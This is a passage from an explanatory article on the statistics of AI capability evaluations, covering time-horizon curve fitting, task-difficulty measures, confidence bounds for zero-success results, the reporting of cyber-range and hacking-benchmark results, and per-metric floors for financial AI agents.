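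A ratio also doesn't show whether a low score comes from a steep slope or a short horizon. A third model that loses 1.2 units per doubling but has a horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes would succeed on 98% of the 15-minute tasks and 29% of the four-hour ones. Its ratio is 0.30, the same as the first model's, although it is better at both lengths.

METR uses 228 tasks and six runs per task, according to its method page, last updated in May 2026. It reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and because a few faulty tasks could change the result.

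### How the choice of curve changes the result

As models approach the upper end of a task collection's difficulty range, the assumed shape of the curve matters more. METR examined this effect in March 2026, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. The standard curve put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. That tenfold gap implies a loss of only about 0.4 units per doubling of task length, so Opus 4.6 would seem to handle longer tasks unusually well.

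Much of that gentle slope came from occasional failures on very short tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved, while the 80% horizon rose to over two hours.

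METR then tried other reasonable fits. Some capped the chance of success at 99.5%, some used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and some assumed no formula. For recent models, these alternative fits lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

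Of these options, giving every model the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR also tried partial pooling, which pulls the separate slopes towards their average, and predictions kept improving as the pull strengthened towards a single shared slope. The slopes may still differ, but even with more than 200 tasks and repeated runs, METR could not estimate the differences well enough for them to be useful. They are even harder to estimate with 20 tasks per subset.

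Nguyen and Fithian kept the common slope but replaced the straight line relating human time to difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Their fits predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures, and most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

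The flat stretch would also distort a two-group comparison. If the easier subset contained tasks of 2 to 8 minutes and the harder one tasks of 8 to 30 minutes, most models would have a ratio near 1 because the two groups are about equally difficult. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is also a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

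### Measuring difficulty

All these curves need a difficulty score, and human time is a rough one even for software. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, because random error helped make them appear longest. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

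Another correction has the opposite effect. METR's human times come from successful attempts, which leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A mistake in a task's length affects all models that attempt it, so comparisons between models can be more reliable than any single horizon.

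Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on questions about videos, where time had little relationship with success, and a study of tasks from many occupations that reached a similar conclusion. They suggest that another measure of difficulty may suit robotics better. An evaluator can check a proposed measure by estimating each task's difficulty with an item response model and plotting the estimates against the measure. If the plot shows no clear relationship, neither a success curve based on that measure nor subsets sorted by it will mean much.

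The hard end of the scale usually has the fewest tasks. None of the 228 tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from five machine-learning tasks rated at eight hours each. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them, so the model may simply be good at that kind of work.

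METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but these are expensive to build. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. Some long tasks also lack a clear pass mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. If every model fails a task, the result cannot show which one has the steeper curve.

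## What to report in a capability evaluation

Evaluators who have only two groups of tasks and a modest number of results can't fit a reliable curve, but they can still choose figures that suit what the reader wants to know. A government may want to know whether a model can break into company networks, while a bank may want to know whether a misspelt instruction will confuse its software agent, and these questions need different figures.

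### Matching the summary to the question

| Question | What to report | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the harder tasks? | Harder-subset success rate and its upper bound | A: 45%, upper bound 65%. B: 30%, upper bound 51% |
| Does rewording or a tool fault break it? | Paired difference, with the numbers of tasks lost and gained | Requires altered versions of the same tasks |
| Which model loses more? | Interaction between model and difficulty | A loses 1.96 more units of log-odds, interval −0.2 to 4.1 |

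The upper bounds are one-sided 95% limits, which means the limit falls below the true success rate in at most 5% of repeated samples. Neither a safety team nor a company that hopes to use Model A for real work needs to know how the model did on the easier tasks. The safety team should look at the upper bound, because its worst mistake is to underestimate a dangerous model. The company should look at the lower bound, which is 26%.

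Suppose Model B's harder tasks are its easier ones altered by rewording or faults, and that it lost two successes and gained none. Its success rate fell by 10 percentage points, and Bonett and Price's formula gives an interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 8. If Model B instead lost four successes and gained two, the fall is still 10 points, but the interval widens to between a fall of 34 and a rise of 16. The evaluator should also run the original tasks a second time. If about six of the 20 results also change between the two original runs, the rewording may have had no effect.

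### Why a low ratio is not reassuring

Model A solves 45% of the harder tasks, half its success rate on the easier tasks. If the harder tasks were cyberattacks, this low ratio would not be a reason to consider the model safe.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, published results with this pattern in 2026. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that involve attacking real software and hardware. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty.

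| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved more than twice as large a share of the hard challenges as Sol, but its ratio of hard to easy success is only 0.62, compared with 1.21 for Sol, which makes Sol look about twice as robust. Irregular sensibly reported the success rates and the totals, 34 challenges for Sol and 86 for Astra, and no ratio. The difficulty labels may also be unreliable, since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones.

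A low ratio can also appear when a new test replaces one that has become too easy. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model's published scores, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and 39.0% on a version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. A score of 39% on recent vulnerabilities still shows considerable ability, although the ratio of 0.39 suggests a collapse. Some of the gap may come from older vulnerabilities that the model had seen in training.

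OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model meets the company's "Critical" safety threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The threshold does not involve a ratio, so a model can meet it whatever its success rate on easier tasks.

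### When a model solves none of the harder tasks

A model that fails all the harder tasks has a ratio of zero, but its true success rate may be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of failing n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model succeeds on 0 of 20 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%. If it still has no successes, the bound falls to about 3% with 100 tasks and about 1% with 300. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks.

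If the evaluator ran 20 tasks once each, the bound applies to the average success rate on tasks of that kind, but if the evaluator ran a single task 20 times, it applies to the chance of success per attempt at that task. If the chance per attempt were 14%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even a very low success rate matters when retries are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. On one cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On a harder challenge, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved when attackers can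 afford the cost. It acknowledges that cost matters less when a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

For unsolved tasks, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before stopping. Twenty failed runs at $3.81 each cost only $76. If the upper bound on the success rate is 14%, the expected cost of a success could be as low as $27, so those failures would be weak evidence that the attack is infeasible.

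The reason for the failures matters too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

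A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version may have been more capable, but even if the earlier one had failed all 10 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would have been 26%.

### Rewriting "B is more robust than A"

The claim that Model B is more robust than Model A rests on ratios of 75% and 50%. Suppose that the tasks are programming problems, and that the easier ones take a skilled person less than an hour. A full report could read:

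> Models A and B each attempted the same 40 programming tasks once. The 20 easier tasks take a skilled programmer less than an hour, and the 20 harder ones take longer. The evaluators fixed this boundary before running the models. All 80 runs finished, and the evaluators excluded no tasks. Model A solved 18 of 20 easier tasks (90%, 95% interval 70% to 97%) and 9 of 20 harder ones (45%, 26% to 66%), a fall of 45 percentage points (20 to 70). Model B solved 8 of 20 easier tasks (40%, 22% to 61%) and 6 of 20 harder ones (30%, 15% to 52%), a fall of 10 points (−19 to 39). Model A's fall was 35 points larger (−4 to 74). Model A is better on the easier tasks. Its three-task lead on the harder tasks could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two models' falls.

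This conclusion is much weaker than the original claim. It also avoids the opposite mistake of claiming that A is better on harder tasks, since the interval for A's 15-point lead runs from about −15 to 45. The intervals for comparisons between the models don't account for the fact that both models attempted the same tasks, so they are probably wider than necessary.

#### Missing runs and test conditions

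The sentence about finished runs matters because the treatment of crashed runs can change the ratio. Suppose that two of Model B's 14 failures on the harder tasks were server crashes. Counting them as failures gives a ratio of 0.75. Leaving them out gives 6 successes in 18 runs, which raises the ratio to 0.83. If both runs would have succeeded, the ratio would be 1.00. Harder tasks usually take longer, which gives the software more time to crash, so the harder subset may have more missing runs.

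Some major evaluations have missing runs. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Including the other 23 could change a model's score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

AISI handled a similar problem more openly in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that both models succeeded in "every completed run". EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. If that run were counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would still be 92%. The runs were repeated attempts on one network, so they give little basis for estimating success on others.

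A report should also describe the test conditions, including the scaffold (the software that operates an agent) and the amount of computation allowed. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A ratio of a harder-task score from one laboratory to an easier-task score from another could therefore reflect the scaffold as much as the model. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per attempt on its cyber ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit.

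#### Plotting harder against easier performance

A scatter plot shows most of the comparison at once, with the success rate on the easier subset on the horizontal axis and the rate on the harder subset on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100%. Each model is a point with error bars in both directions. Model A is at (90%, 45%) and Model B is at (40%, 30%).

The diagonal marks equal performance on both subsets, and a model's vertical distance below it is the percentage-point loss. The slope of a line from the origin to the point is the model's robustness ratio. B has the higher ratio, so its line is steeper, even though A's point is higher. The diagonal passes through the region covered by B's error bars but not A's. If the evaluator has results from many other models, adding them as faint points shows what performance to expect at each baseline.

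### When a ratio can stay

A ratio can be a useful summary when the models have similar baselines, the subsets are large, and the evaluator has a reason to divide one score by the other. An added step that every model is equally likely to pass, like the login to the unreliable website, is one such reason. If two models with baselines of 60% and 65% each lose one unit of log-odds, their ratios are 0.59 and 0.62, so the difference in baselines has little effect on the ratios.

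The subsets may need to be larger than evaluators expect. A model that solves 120 of 200 easier tasks and 72 of 200 harder ones has a ratio of 0.60, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.75. These subsets are large enough to show a clear loss, but too small to distinguish the model from another with a ratio of 0.65. Printing the counts and the interval beside the ratio lets readers see this.

### Recovering counts from a published ratio

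Readers often find a ratio without the information needed to judge it. They can reconstruct some of it:

1. Establish what the figure measures. It may be the share kept or the share lost, and the evaluator may have clamped it or averaged several ratios.
2. Find both success rates. If the source gives only the ratio and the baseline, multiply them to get the harder-subset rate.
3. Multiply each rate by the number of runs in that subset. The results should be close to whole numbers. If they are not, the test may give partial credit, or some runs may be missing.
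4. Calculate an interval from the counts, using the number of tasks as the sample size when each task had several runs.
5. If the source gives a 95% interval for the ratio but no counts, estimate the standard error of the log-ratio as (ln upper limit − ln lower limit)/3.92.

For the last step, Model B's interval of 0.32 to 1.77 gives a standard error of 0.44. This calculation assumes that the interval is symmetric on a log scale. If it is, the product of the two limits should be close to the square of the ratio, and here both are about 0.56. A reader can use the standard errors for two models to calculate an interval for the gap between their ratios.

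Readers can learn very little from the ratio alone, even if they know the number of tasks. With 20 tasks per subset, a ratio of 0.75 could mean 3 successes on one subset and 4 on the other, with an interval from 0.19 to 2.9, or 15 and 20 successes, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.97.

Several rounded percentages from the same test can narrow down the number of runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. If every model made the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits all four figures is 105 runs per model. That would be 21 tasks with five runs each, and AISI used five runs per task at this level in its April report.

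On that reading, the models succeeded 75, 72, 55 and 51 times, and GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three runs. Treating the 21 tasks as the sample gives GPT-5.5 an interval from about 50% to 86%, far too wide to show which of the two is better. The reconstruction is uncertain because larger numbers, such as 185 runs on 37 tasks, also fit.

Sometimes the counts can't be recovered from the published percentages. If Irregular's percentages are shares of challenges solved, they fit a hard tier of 41 challenges as well as one of 100. Sol would have solved 7 of 41 hard challenges and 6 of 43 easy ones in the first case, and 17 of 100 hard and 5 of 35 easy in the second. Either way, the interval for Sol's ratio of about 1.2 runs from a little under 0.5 to about 3, so its apparent robustness may be due to chance.

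### Reporting standards and current practice

Irregular and AISI both report results by difficulty, which is more informative than a single average, but each omits different details. Irregular gives the total number of challenges but not the number in each tier. The missing counts matter most for the elite tier, where neither model solved any challenges. If that tier contained nine challenges, the upper bound on each model's success rate would be 28%.

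AISI's April report plots each model's success rate at four difficulty levels and states the number of runs and the token budget. For The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, it gives the average number of steps completed as well as the number of full successes. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The step counts include progress made in failed attempts, which a success rate ignores. But the text gives no confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert tasks, and 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 60%.

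*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would fill most of these gaps. It covers tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but much of it applies to other subjects. Developers who follow it would report, among other things, the number of test items, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

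Stating in advance what would rule out a capability can reveal that a test is too small. Suppose an evaluator will rule out a capability only if the upper bound on the model's success rate on harder tasks is below 10%. A test with 20 harder tasks can't meet that standard, because the upper bound is 14% even if the model fails every task. The evaluator needs at least 29 tasks, and with exactly 29 the model must fail them all.

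*Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposal, asks evaluators to explain a score's floor and ceiling, and how subgroup results relate to the overall figure. For a robustness ratio, that would mean disclosing the baseline and any clamping. Neither proposal can guarantee a good test, and McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation.

### Composite scores and minimum levels

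Some evaluators combine several metrics into one score, as Princeton did by averaging three clamped ratios. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that ranking systems by one number is "easy and actionable", but that it is often more important to understand when and why models fail. An agent with ratios of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.40 for faults, format changes and paraphrases has the same average as an agent with 0.80 on all three, but only the first has a serious problem with paraphrases.

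An alternative is to keep the metrics separate and require a minimum result on each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents at financial firms. A profile describes one agent as a particular firm has set it up, including its tools and permissions. It states how independently the agent works, where it may operate, what actions it may take and what controls contain it.

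The firm sets the minimum results, called floors, before testing. If the agent fails a safety floor, the firm can't issue the profile, even if average performance is high. Hsu and colleagues want the profile to report success across repeated runs, robustness to disturbances, attempts at prohibited actions and several other measures, without combining them into a single score.

They apply a similar rule to the quality of the evidence. A claim is at Level 1 if the firm has only asserted it, Level 2 if the firm has tested it, and Level 3 if an independent assessor has tested it. The profile's headline level is the lowest level among its four parts. If an assessor has tested three parts and the firm has only asserted the fourth, the headline is Level 1, whereas the average would be 2.5. The profile also shows each part's level beside the headline.

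Floors prevent a good result on one metric from compensating for a bad result on another, but which models pass depends on the metric chosen. A floor of 0.70 on the robustness ratio would pass Model B and fail Model A, while a floor of 40% on harder-task success would pass Model A and fail Model B. For a firm that needs the harder tasks done, the success rate on those tasks is the better choice.

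Small samples also make floors unreliable. Suppose a firm requires 80% success and tests an agent on 20 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would score at least 80% about two times in five. The firm could instead require the one-sided 95% lower bound to exceed 80%, but then an agent would need a perfect score to pass, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass only 12% of the time. Testing on more tasks reduces the risk of both passing weak agents and failing good ones.

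Adding more floors makes it more likely that a good agent will fail one by bad luck. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of ten floors has only a 60% chance of passing them all, if the results are independent. A firm can limit this problem by setting floors only for failures that would make the agent unacceptable and reporting other metrics without a pass mark.
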